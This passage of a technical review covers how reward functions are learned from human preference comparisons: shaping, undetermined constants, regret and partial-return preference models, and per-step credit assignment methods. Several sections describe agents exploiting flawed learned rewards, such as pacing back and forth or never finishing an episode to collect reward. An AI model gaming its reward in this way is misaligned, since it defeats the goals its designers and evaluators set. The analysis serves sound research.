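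Most people would choose the advance. Suppose an evaluator's answers also reflect a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. The advance then scores −2 − (−5) = 3 and the retreat scores −5 − (−2) = −3. The difference is 6, and the probability of choosing the advance is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−6)) ≈ 0.998

A reward model that gives zero for every move cannot fit the evaluator's preference for progress. Giving +1 for each move towards the goal and −1 for each move away does fit it, and this is the same bonus that a designer would have added with this potential. The learned reward therefore includes shaping because the evaluator preferred progress. The result is the same if the original reward is −1 per move, because both segments then have a partial return of −3, which cannot account for the preference.

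This shaping is harmless, since a robot that steps forward and back gains nothing. Another evaluator might give credit for advances and overlook retreats. Her answers would fit a reward of +1 for a move towards the goal and 0 for a move away, which the robot could collect repeatedly by going back and forth. Both evaluators would prefer an advance to a retreat, but comparing a step forward and back with standing still for two steps could tell them apart. The evaluator who counts retreats is indifferent, while the one who overlooks them prefers the pacing robot with probability 0.73. A dataset without such queries may not show which kind of shaping it contains.

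Discounting causes a subtler problem. Christiano and colleagues did not discount rewards within a segment when they fitted the reward model, but they trained their agents with γ = 0.99 in Atari and 0.995 in robotics. If an evaluator writes Φ(s′) − Φ(s) into the reward, the agent receives

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is proper potential-based shaping. The last term is an extra reward for being in a state with high potential. With γ = 0.99, it is only 1% of the potential per step, but if an agent stays in such a state forever, the discounted total equals the whole potential. An agent could therefore gain by waiting in a high-potential state instead of finishing the task, depending on how much finishing is worth.

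### The undetermined constant

Comparisons of equal-length segments also determine the reward only up to an additive constant, because adding c to every step's reward raises both segments' totals equally. The constant doesn't matter if every episode has the same number of steps T, because adding Tc to every return doesn't change their order.

In the original corridor, the robot controls how long the episode lasts. If c is above 1, every detour increases its total reward, so it never finishes. In tasks where the agent should keep going, a constant can instead make it stop early. If balancing a pole gives a reward of 1 per step until it falls, adding −2 to each step makes the reward negative, and the best policy is to drop the pole at once.

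An explicit bonus can also favour longer episodes if the agent receives it at every step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which tests rewards written by language models, warns of this. A bonus given only once, for reaching a milestone, can't accumulate this way, but it can still change which trajectory is best.

These errors can also make a method look better than it is. An algorithm that gives every state a negative reward will do well on any task where the agent should finish quickly, even if it has learned nothing else. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, tests for this with two versions of the same environment. In both, the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or leave for a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a fixed bias towards ending or prolonging episodes fails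 one of them.

Human data can produce the same failure. Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from online workers in a grid-world delivery task, where an episode ends when the agent reaches the destination or fails by hitting a sheep. They fitted a reward with the usual Bradley–Terry model of partial returns and scored the resulting policy on a scale where random movement gets 0 and the best policy gets 1. When the data contained no segments in which an episode ended early, the policy scored −12.7. Fitting a regret-based model, which is sensitive to the constant, to the same data produced a policy that scored 0.999.

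The segments that ended early made the difference because Knox and colleagues treated a finished episode as continuing in a final state with a reward of zero. Suppose the robot enters the goal on the first step of a three-step segment. The segment then contains one real move and two steps of zero reward. Adding a constant c to the reward for each real move changes this segment's total by c, but changes the total for three ordinary moves by 3c. The predicted answer therefore depends on c, so the data can determine it. With such segments included, each random fifth or tenth of the human data was enough for near-optimal behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also found that adding segment pairs that reduce this ambiguity led to near-optimal behaviour more often in all its human datasets.

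The fix assumes that people see the time after an episode as worth nothing, which may be wrong if, for example, finishing a delivery frees the robot for other useful work. Knox and colleagues found that papers rarely discuss the assumptions behind other common remedies either. Shifting the average reward to zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, makes an average step neutral, but in the corridor every step before the goal should have a negative reward. Christiano and colleagues avoided the worst consequences by hiding the ends of episodes. In the robotics tasks, they replaced the early end after a fall with a penalty that the robot had to learn about.

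If no further feedback is available, one can choose a policy that limits the loss from not knowing the true reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) gather all the reward functions that fit the feedback into a "feasible set". Most algorithms pick one member of this set arbitrarily and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the output whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest.

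Suppose the corridor has a limit of 100 steps and only two candidates remain, c = 0 and c = 2. A robot that reaches the goal after k steps has a return of 101 − k under the first candidate and 101 + k under the second. Compared with the best policy, it loses k − 4 if c = 0 and 100 − k if c = 2. The robust choice is to arrive after 52 steps, which loses 48 either way. This policy is bad under both candidates, but the calculation shows how much return the robot could lose because of the missing information, which Skalse and colleagues' results do not show. If 48 is too much, the designer needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm only estimates how much better one given policy is than another, which is a narrower problem.

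### Are learned rewards better shaped?

Christiano and colleagues found that robots trained on a reward learned from 1,400 scripted answers did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward. They suggested, but didn't test, that the learned reward was "slightly better shaped" because it gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

The human results on Ant and Enduro seem to support the idea, but for different reasons. On Ant, contractors received written instructions to check first whether each robot was upright, and to compare speed to the right only if both were upright or neither was. The task's own reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than the contractors' answers. The helpful shaping came from a rule that the researchers wrote and the contractors applied by eye.

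In Enduro, the instructions were to pass as many cars as possible and not be passed. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it can learn little from the true reward or from a scripted teacher that follows the score. People gave credit for getting closer to passing, which helped the agent explore. But the agent they trained only matched DQN, a different algorithm, so switching algorithms might have helped about as much.

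Neither case has the guarantee of potential-based shaping. The rule for Ant ranks posture above speed, so a robot standing still ranks above one that moves quickly after falling over. This did not hurt the final score, perhaps because the robot has to stay upright to run well. Each finding also rests on a single run with human answers.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) provides a more direct test. It examines what a reward model learns if evaluators prefer segments whose decisions are closer to optimal, an assumption called the regret preference model. Under this assumption, the usual fitting procedure learns the advantage of each action under an optimal policy. The advantage function is already shaped with the ideal potential, the optimal value function V. Without discounting, the shaped reward is R + V(s′)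 − V(s), and its average over the possible next states is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the advantage. In the original corridor, moving right then has a reward of 0 and moving left has a reward of −2.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 small grid worlds, with 100,000 simulated, error-free comparisons. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from the fitted function than from the true reward, and fastest from the exact advantage. So a learned reward can be better shaped than the true one, at least when the answers follow the regret model. The experiment does not show how large the benefit is with human answers, or with the few thousand comparisons that people usually provide.

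Errors in the fitted function can cancel this benefit. If every value in the corridor is 1.5 too high, moving right earns 1.5 and moving left earns −0.5. The robot then gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, so it keeps doing that and never reaches the goal. The best action in each state still has the highest value, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action is unaffected. Knox and colleagues compared this agent with one that sums the same function over time as a reward. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, the two performed differently in only 75.

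In 73 of those, the loop with the highest total reward correctly predicted which agent did better. The agent that adds up rewards never ends the episode if any loop has a positive total, and always ends it if all loops have negative totals. Segments that continue past the end of an episode moved the highest value in each state closer to its correct level of zero, but some error remained.

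## What people judge when they compare two segments

The usual way of fitting a reward to preferences assumes that the evaluator compared the rewards within the two segments. She may have judged something else, such as how well the agent acted or how promising its final position looks. The same preference supports different conclusions about the reward, depending on what she judged.

### Three preference models

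The three preference models below all use the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model and differ only in the score that they give a segment. For a segment that starts in state s₀ and ends in state sₙ, the quantities are:

partial return = Σ r

regret = V\*(s₀) − [Σ r + V\*(sₙ)]

bootstrapped return = Σ r + V(sₙ)

V\* is the value of a state under an optimal policy. Regret is the amount by which the segment lowers the best return still available. Less regret is better, so the segment's score is negative regret. This formula applies when each action has only one possible outcome. In general, regret is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a) over the steps, which is the negated sum of the optimal advantages. The V in the bootstrapped return is the reward the evaluator expects after the segment ends, whether or not she is right.

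All three models disagree about a pair of segments in the four-cell corridor. In the first segment, the robot walks from cell 1 to cell 3. In the second, it starts next to the goal in cell 4, steps back and returns. Suppose the evaluator expects the robot to act optimally after the segment ends.

| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2→3 | −2 | 0 | 97 |
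| 4→3→4 | −2 | 2 | 98 |

The partial return model predicts that she is equally likely to choose either segment. The regret model predicts that she prefers the walk to cell 3 with probability 0.88, because the robot wastes no moves. The bootstrapped return model predicts that she prefers the other segment with probability 0.73, because it ends next to the goal. If both segments started in the same cell, the last two models would agree, because V\*(s₀) would cancel.

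The two models also differ when luck affects the outcome. A winning lottery ticket brings a high partial return, but buying it was a bad decision, so its regret is high. In the gamble with a prize of 11 and a loss of 10, an evaluator who judges by regret ranks both winning and losing above the safe action, because gambling was the right choice. With a prize of 9, she ranks both below the safe action. It is therefore possible to learn which action is better from her answers even if she never makes a mistake, but not from error-free answers based on partial return.

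Knox and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2022. If an evaluator judges by regret and compares every possible pair of segments of some fixed length infinitely often, any reward function that fits her answers perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true one. This is because a segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. The segments at the top of her ranking therefore contain all the optimal actions, and any reward function that reproduces the ranking must make the same actions optimal. The result holds with or without noise in the answers, and even if the learner does not know the discount factor.

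Partial return has no such guarantee. For example, if segments contain only one transition, the discount factor cannot be inferred from the answers, because there is no later reward to discount. The theorem is a reason to want people to judge by regret, but they may not do so, because it requires them to recognise good decisions.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van moves one cell at a time, and each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins pay $1 and roadblocks cost $1. Reaching the destination pays $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the episode. Bad moves are easy to spot, but the best move is hard to find from most cells, which makes the game a demanding test for the regret model.

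Online workers learned the rules on practice maps and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the score of every segment under each model. Of the 143 people who took part, they excluded 58 for failing a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep to no collision. The remaining 50 people, about a third of the total, gave 1,812 answers, so the results describe attentive people who understood the game.

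The regret model predicted these answers better than the partial return model, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 56% to the answer a person chose, and the partial return model about 54%, so neither predicted individual answers well. The researchers had also picked many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller on randomly chosen pairs.

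A more flexible model describes people's choices better. It has separate weights for the value of the starting state, the rewards in the segment and the value of the final state, and its loss was 0.55. The table compares the fitted weights, scaled so that the weight on rewards is 1, with the weights each simpler model assumes. The bootstrapped return here uses optimal values.

| | Starting value | Rewards in segment | Final value |
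|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the final position almost as much weight as the rewards, which is strong evidence against partial return. They gave the starting position only about half the weight that the regret model requires, which puts them midway between regret and bootstrapped return. Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but this improved none of the models.

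To compare the resulting policies, they split the answers, including those about segments that ended early, into random subsets and fitted a reward function to each subset. The regret and partial return models both always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but the regret model succeeded more often with about 18 to 90. At every dataset size, the regret model also matched or beat the bootstrapped return model with optimal values. On 100 new maps with the same rewards, regret and partial return did about equally well at four dataset sizes, and regret did better at the others.

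Simulations gave a similar result when each model learned from answers that followed its own assumptions. With 30 answers per map, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on 83 of 100 random maps, and the partial return model did so on 73. With 3,000 answers, the numbers were 96 and 91, so the choice of model matters most when answers are scarce.

However, the regret model is much harder to fit, because a segment's regret depends on the optimal values under the candidate reward, which changes at every training step. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again each time by preparing 70 policies in advance and recording how often each one would encounter coins, sheep and the other features that determine the reward. They could then quickly estimate each policy's return under any candidate reward and use approximately the best one. This worked for a grid with six features, although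 the training loss was unstable. A robot controlled from camera images would need a different method.

### When the algorithm assumes the wrong model

Most systems assume that people judge segments by partial return, and these systems still work well. In 2023, Knox and colleagues offered an explanation. If people judge by regret, the usual fitting procedure learns the optimal advantage A\*, because its loss doesn't require the fitted function to be a reward. The algorithm then uses A\* as if it were a reward.

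Mistaking advantages for rewards is harmless if the fit is exact. In every state, the best action has an advantage of zero and all worse actions have negative advantages. So an agent that collects advantages as rewards can never get a total above zero, and it reaches zero only by choosing an optimal action every time. This holds for any discount factor.

Errors in the fitted function can still trap the agent in a loop or end the episode too soon, as in the corridor. Knox and colleagues confirmed the cause by subtracting each state's highest value from all of that state's values, so that the best action scored zero. On 90 small grids, an agent that used the corrected function as a reward behaved just like one that always took the highest-valued action. They advise against making this correction routinely, because it can change the optimal policy if people's answers do follow partial return.

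Even a perfect advantage function can fail if the environment changes, because an action's advantage depends on where the action leads. Suppose someone opens a door from cell 1 of the corridor straight to the goal. From cell 2, the robot should now go left, for a return of 99 instead of 98. The robot can work this out from the true reward, but the learned advantage of stepping left is still −2, because that step used to be a detour.

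The same reasoning applies to language models. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT fitted a reward to comparisons of single responses, then trained the model as if each conversation ended after its next response, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify if the learned function is a reward, since a response can affect the rest of the conversation, but that if it is an advantage, it already includes those later effects and picking the highest-scoring response is correct. They are reinterpreting existing methods and did not test whether people who rate responses judge them this way.

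### Learning a policy directly

If people's answers reveal advantages, there may be no need to fit a reward at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned the regret model into a method that trains a policy directly. They use a version of reinforcement learning called maximum entropy, in which the agent earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. The constant α sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy then chooses every action with some probability, and better actions more often:

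π\*(a|s) = exp(A\*(s,a)/α)

Taking logarithms gives A\*(s,a) = α log π\*(a|s). One can therefore replace every advantage in the regret model with the logarithm of a probability that the policy already computes. Without discounting, the probability of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[Σ₁ log π(a|s) − Σ₂ log π(a|s)]))

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are sums over the steps of each segment. Suppose α = 1 and the policy gives the two actions in segment 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and those in segment 2 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.72 and 0.20, so P = 0.72/(0.72 + 0.20), or about 0.78. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. If the evaluator picks segment 1, it makes the actions in that segment more likely and those in segment 2 less likely.

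This also solves the problem of the undetermined constant, because adding the same number to every advantage would multiply every probability in a state by the same factor, and they would no longer sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues proved that the method finds the optimal policy if people judge by regret and give unlimited answers. With limited data, the learned policy is still optimal for some reward function, but many policies may fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has recorded. Practical versions therefore need extra terms that discourage such actions.

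On simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with camera images as input, the method matched earlier approaches that fit a reward and then run reinforcement learning. It was 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it beat them on five of six tasks. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a variant of the method.

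A learner that skips learning the reward cannot work out a new policy when the environment changes, as with the door in the corridor. This approach also depends on the evaluator knowing which decisions are good.

### Goals and beliefs

An evaluator may know what she wants but be mistaken about how to get it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. One segment takes it to the left edge of a grid, for a total reward of −1, and the other takes it towards the treasure, for a total reward of −2. The first segment has the higher partial return, but most people would choose the second unless they believed that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure.

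Suppose the evaluator believes this and is wrong. A learner that uses the real layout and models her as judging by regret can explain her choice only by inferring a large reward near the left edge, which treats her mistaken belief as a goal. Contrastive preference learning has a related problem, because it learns the policy that would be best if her beliefs were true. That is a serious weakness if people want an AI system to make better decisions than they can.

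Marklund and Van Roy's solution is to learn two functions together, a reward r for each step and a value V for the final state:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Σ₁ r + V(end₁) − Σ₂ r − V(end₂)]))

The evaluator's hopes for the left edge then go into V, and r contains only what she wants. After training, the learner discards V and plans with r and its own knowledge of the environment. The data can separate r from V because r counts at every step, while V counts once per segment. When two segments end in the same state, V cancels and the comparison depends only on the rewards.

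They also proved a theorem about when this works. It assumes that a reward function can describe the evaluator's preferences over endless futures, that she compares two clips by comparing the futures she imagines after them, and that her imagined future settles into the same long-run pattern wherever the clip ends. Under these assumptions, if r and V reproduce all her choices between clips, then r ranks endless futures as she does, however wrong her beliefs are.

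To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One knew the walls were solid, and the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both sets of answers, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. That is nearly three times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game, even though the grid's reward has only 25 values. Learning was slower when the simulated people gave more weight to the future, and faster when both segments ended in the same state.

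Fitting only a reward to such answers can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose that in some state one action is worth 0 and another 0.5, but the clip of the worse action ends in a state that the evaluator values at 1, and the clip of the better action ends in one that she values at −1. She will prefer the clip of the worse action, because its total is 1 and the other's is −0.5. If pairs like this are common enough in the data, a reward that depends only on the state and action will rank the worse action higher. The bootstrapped model is safer because it also works for people who do judge by partial return, in which case it learns a V of zero.

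Marklund and Van Roy found that none of the three models recovers the right reward if people judge decisions by regret and have wrong beliefs. How much harm the wrong beliefs do depends on what the evaluator judges. Suppose she scores a segment by its rewards plus the change in her own value estimates, V(sₙ) − V(s₀), using the states she actually sees. This amounts to potential-based shaping with V as the potential, so the optimal policy does not change, even if V is wrong. Wrong beliefs do harm when she instead credits an action for where she thinks it leads. For example, she might praise a step into the left wall because she believes it takes the robot to the treasure, although the robot stays where it is.

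The delivery experiment does not show which of these things people do, because the outcome of every move in that game was certain and the participants had learned the rules. Marklund and Van Roy's evaluators were programs that followed the bootstrapped model exactly. Whether their method can separate real people's goals from their beliefs is still unknown.

### Changing how people answer

Researchers can try to influence people to judge segments as a preference model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits how they already judge. Every study does this to some extent. For example, Christiano and colleagues' instructions to contractors directed attention to outcomes instead of decisions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested such influences deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the delivery game and randomly assigned groups of participants.

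In the first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return next to it, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Each display moved people's answers towards the preference model based on the quantity shown, and the rewards learned from those answers were generally better. But both displays require the true reward, so they can't be used when the reward has to be learned from people's answers.

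The next experiment instead trained ten people to calculate partial return and ten to calculate regret, while another ten learned neither. Both kinds of training brought answers much closer to the intended model. The learned rewards improved with regret training but got worse with partial return training. The researchers attribute this decline to the ambiguities that partial return leaves in the reward.

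When the experiment was repeated with a different game for the comparisons, training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, probably because regret is harder to calculate. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already followed the regret model fairly closely. The learned rewards improved after both kinds of training.

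The simplest intervention was to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage partial return, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage regret. Both new questions led to near-optimal policies more often, but the shift in people's answers was small and statistically significant only for partial return.

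The effect of a question's wording is hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random exits, a question meant to make people consider expected future reward moved them significantly towards judging by regret instead.

The evidence on questions is also limited. Each group had nine or ten people, and in the main question experiment the researchers excluded 33 of 60 recruits. The statistical tests treat the 450 to 500 answers per group as independent, although answers from the same person are likely to be similar.

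These methods may change the data without bringing the learned reward any closer to what people want. When people were trained to use partial return, they followed that model more closely, but the learned reward got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they are trying to change only how people express their aims, not the aims themselves. This is convincing in their experiments, because the instructions fixed the aims in dollars and the researchers scored the final policies in the same dollars, so they could check whether the learned reward led to policies that served those aims.

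Elsewhere, nobody has a true reward to check against. The researchers cite studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, and suggest treating such answers as survey responses rather than measurements of a fixed preference. On this view, no wording is neutral, and "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each person to choose a standard. Developers therefore have good reason to choose the question carefully, but answers that fit the model better do not show that the question was a good one. To find that out, they would have to show people how the trained agent behaves and ask whether it is what they wanted.

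It may also help to ask more than one question. In the researchers' example, answers based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner gets more information from both kinds of answer than from either alone.

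## Dividing a segment's judgement among its steps

An evaluator gives one answer for a whole segment, whether she judges rewards, decisions or final positions, but policy training usually needs a number for each step. Suppose she prefers a five-step segment in which a robot arm opens a door, and the reward model gives the rejected segment a total of 0. The table shows four of the many ways to divide a total of 2 among the preferred segment's steps.

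| | Reach | Grip | Pull | Bump frame | Let go | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| One decisive step | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Good and bad steps | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All four predict her answer with the same probability, 0.88, so the training loss doesn't favour any of them, but they would produce very different policies. An even split gives the arm no reason to prefer one of these steps to another, and the split in the last row rewards it for hitting the door frame. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, describe this as a mismatch, because the training loss depends only on the model's sums over segments, while policy training uses its output for single steps.

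More comparisons reduce the ambiguity, as they did for the walking robot's stride and wobble, but real datasets often contain only a few hundred. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the choice among reward functions that fit the data can then become arbitrary. A model may have the right totals for the labelled segments and still fail on new behaviour. In longer segments, more steps could account for the judgement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses comparisons of full trajectories and suggests this as the cause of noise in its results.

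Some reward models divide a segment's reward almost evenly among its steps. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the rewards that a standard model predicted in a box-closing task. The predicted rewards were almost flat within each segment, unlike the true rewards. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley–Terry loss, which they say stops separating two segments once the preferred one has the higher total. That claim is too strong, because the loss's push fades gradually and is still 0.27 when the preferred segment's total is higher by 1. The equal push on every step of a segment is probably a larger cause, since neighbouring steps also give the network similar inputs.

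### Weighting whole segments

PAWS, the method of Taranovic and colleagues, avoids relying on any particular division. A network first learns an advantage for each step, by fitting the sums over segments to preferences with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. After that, the method uses only the sums. If A(τ) is the total advantage of a recorded segment τ, its weight is

w(τ) = exp(A(τ)/λ)

The policy π then learns to imitate the recorded actions by maximising

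Σ w(τ) [ Σ log π(a|s) ]

where the outer sum runs over segments and the inner one over the steps of each segment. Every action in a segment has the same weight. With λ = 1, all five actions in the door example have a weight of e², or about 7.4, whichever row of the table the network has learned. If each action's weight came from its own advantage instead, the last row would give 7.4 to the bump and 1 to everything else.

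The exponential comes from an optimisation problem. Among all ways of reweighting the recorded segments, Taranovic and colleagues look for the one with the highest average advantage that stays within a set distance of the original data. The constant λ reflects how tight that limit is. If it is too small, a few segments dominate, and if it is too large, the policy copies good and bad segments almost equally. Taranovic and colleagues set it through the effective number of segments:

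n = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

When λ = 1, three segments with total advantages of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so n is about 2. For robot-arm tasks, λ was chosen so that n was 10% of the number of segments.

Tests of the method used ten Meta-World tasks and segments of 64 steps. The scripted teacher was an expert policy, which preferred the segment whose actions it was more likely to take. The table gives average success rates for two kinds of advantage network.

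| | Segment weights | Single-step weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, 50 preferences | 51% | 40% |
| Transformer, 50 preferences | 52% | 44% |
| Simple network, 500 preferences | 78% | 67% |
| Transformer, 500 preferences | 78% | 63% |

The two columns differ only in how the policy uses the advantages, so comparing them isolates the effect of working with whole segments. PAWS had a smaller lead over the strongest earlier methods. With 500 preferences, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that used a learned per-step function reached 70.7%, while plain imitation of all the recordings reached 57.3%.

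In another test, Taranovic and colleagues trained the Transformer once on 500 preferences between 64-step segments, then used shorter segments for the policy updates. The success rate fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. The advantage network was the same each time, so the drop came from applying it to shorter segments than it had been trained to rank. With 8 steps, most of the benefit over single-step weights was gone.

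They also varied the length of the segments that the teacher compared, adding comparisons at shorter lengths to keep the number of labelled steps about equal. With one-step segments, the two kinds of weight are identical. Single-step weights did sharply worse as segments grew to about 16 steps, and stayed poor at longer lengths. Segment weights held up much better. A single step would give a person too little to judge, although a program can compare segments that short.

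Segment weights do not fully solve credit assignment. The researchers ranked the actions in each segment by the probability the expert gave them, and compared this ranking with the trained policy's ranking. The average correlation was 0.22 with segment weights and 0.05 with single-step weights, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A test with people gave similar results to the scripted one. Ten people who were not authors each made 50 comparisons on two tasks, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's answers. On Door Open, the two versions of PAWS succeeded 86% and 82% of the time, against 77% for the best alternative. On Button Press, they succeeded 56% and 57% of the time, against 55% for the best alternative. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the simple network's Door Open result differed significantly from the best alternative, and only under the less strict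 of two corrections. The researchers did not try single-step weights with human answers.

The recordings also suit the method. They came from four policies saved at different stages of training, which succeeded 2%, 41%, 83% and 100% of the time on Door Open. A segment from a poor policy is likely to be poor throughout, so one weight describes all its steps fairly well. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that single-step weights would probably do better if errors were independent from one action to the next, as when researchers add random noise to an expert's actions. They consider lasting differences in skill more realistic, for example among people operating a robot remotely. But a skilled operator can slip once, and PAWS would copy the slip with the same weight as the good actions around it. Only other segments where similar slips have low weights could correct this.

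*SP3O* (2026) also works with whole segments and has no reward model. It estimates the probability P that an evaluator prefers one segment to the other, then inverts the logistic function to recover the difference between their returns, log(P/(1 − P)). If P is 0.88, the difference is 2, as in the door example, and no step has to be given a reward.

### Rewards that depend on history

A standard reward model gives the same state and action the same reward wherever they occur. But people watch a segment in order, and an early event can change what a later one is worth. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) includes a task in which an agent must fetch a key before entering a treasure zone. The state contains only the agent's position, so a reward based on state and action alone can't fit both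 entering with the key and entering without it.

Their solution is a recurrent network, which updates a hidden state h at each step and uses it to calculate the reward:

return = Σ R(s, a, h)

The researchers trained the network with memory on the returns of whole trajectories, which a program calculated from the true reward. On the key task, its mean squared error in predicted returns was 0.39, against 7.76 for a network without memory. The agent also receives the memory, h, because its other inputs don't show whether it has the key. The approach assumes that a compact memory captures everything relevant in the history. Here the researchers knew that two numbers would be enough and set the size of h accordingly.

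Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, also dropped the assumption that every step counts equally in a person's judgement. Citing psychological research on how strongly people respond to remarkable moments, they score a segment by a weighted sum:

score = Σ w r̂

A step's reward r̂ depends on the steps up to that point, and its weight w depends on the whole segment. The score replaces the partial return in the Bradley–Terry model. In a maze, the weights rose sharply when a four-legged robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

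Kim and colleagues labelled the comparisons themselves. On four maze tasks, agents trained on the resulting rewards averaged 49, against 20 with a standard reward model and 24 with a recurrent model like Early's. Agents trained on the tasks' own rewards averaged 59. A Hopper also learned to do double backflips from 300 queries. A reward model without memory failed on this task, which requires counting rotations.

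The weights also make the rewards ambiguous, because a step with weight 0.5 and reward 2 adds as much to the score as one with weight 0.25 and reward 4. Kim and colleagues give the agent r̂ without w, so these two steps would affect the policy differently even though they contributed equally to the predicted preference.

Later comparisons suggest that the method's extra flexibility can help, but not reliably. Gao and colleagues tested it on eight Meta-World tasks with 100 preferences each. It did worse than a standard reward model on seven tasks, though the gap was less than a percentage point on two of those. Its average success rate was 34%, against 45% for the standard model. In tests by Taranovic and colleagues, it was the best of the earlier methods, with 73.5% from 500 preferences. It was also the best of them with only 50, so the number of labels does not explain the disagreement.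 The two groups used different recordings and partly different tasks.

### Estimating which steps mattered

Kim and colleagues learn the weights from the same preferences as the rewards. Verma and Metcalf instead estimate each step's importance from a world model, a network that learns to predict the next state from earlier states and actions. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, treats the network's attention weights as a measure of importance. These weights control how much each earlier step contributes to the prediction.

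For each segment, the method multiplies the reward model's own predicted total by each step's share of the attention. If the total is 2 and the shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the targets are 0.2, 0.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Training then adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × mean squared difference between rewards and targets

The constant λ balances the two parts. The preferences still have to determine which segments should get high totals, and when Verma and Metcalf made the penalty dominate, the agent learned nothing.

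The method's normalised success rate averaged 0.66 over six Meta-World tasks, against 0.56 for PEBBLE, which uses the same underlying algorithm without the penalty. Splitting each total evenly worked about as well as PEBBLE, so the gain depended on which steps received the attention. On a window-opening task, the method did better with 20% of the answers wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. Part of the improvement may come from giving the reward model information about how the environment behaves, because another way of providing that information also beat PEBBLE, though by less.

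Verma and Metcalf assume that the steps most useful for predicting the future are also the ones that influence a person's preference. Their experiments do not test this, because the scripted teacher added up true rewards and gave every step equal weight. They show only that attention helped recover those rewards. Another limitation is that all the targets in a segment have the same sign, because attention shares are never negative. The penalty therefore works against a division like the third row of the door example, in which a good segment contains a bad step.

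Gao and colleagues estimate each step's importance from an expert demonstration instead. They measure the distance d from the step to the most similar step in the demonstration, and give the step a weight proportional to exp(−d/τ), where τ is now a constant that controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. With τ = 1, steps at distances 0, 1 and 2 have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The segment's score is the weighted sum of its rewards, as in Preference Transformer, but the preferences do not affect the weights.

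With one demonstration and 100 preferences per task, the method averaged 62% success on the eight Meta-World tasks. The standard reward model averaged 45% and the best other preference method 54%, but neither had the demonstration. The method assumes that the steps resembling expert behaviour are the ones that matter, which is questionable for rejected segments. If an evaluator rejects a segment because the arm drops an object, and nothing similar happens in the demonstration, the method gives the drop little weight.

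### Redistributing a known total

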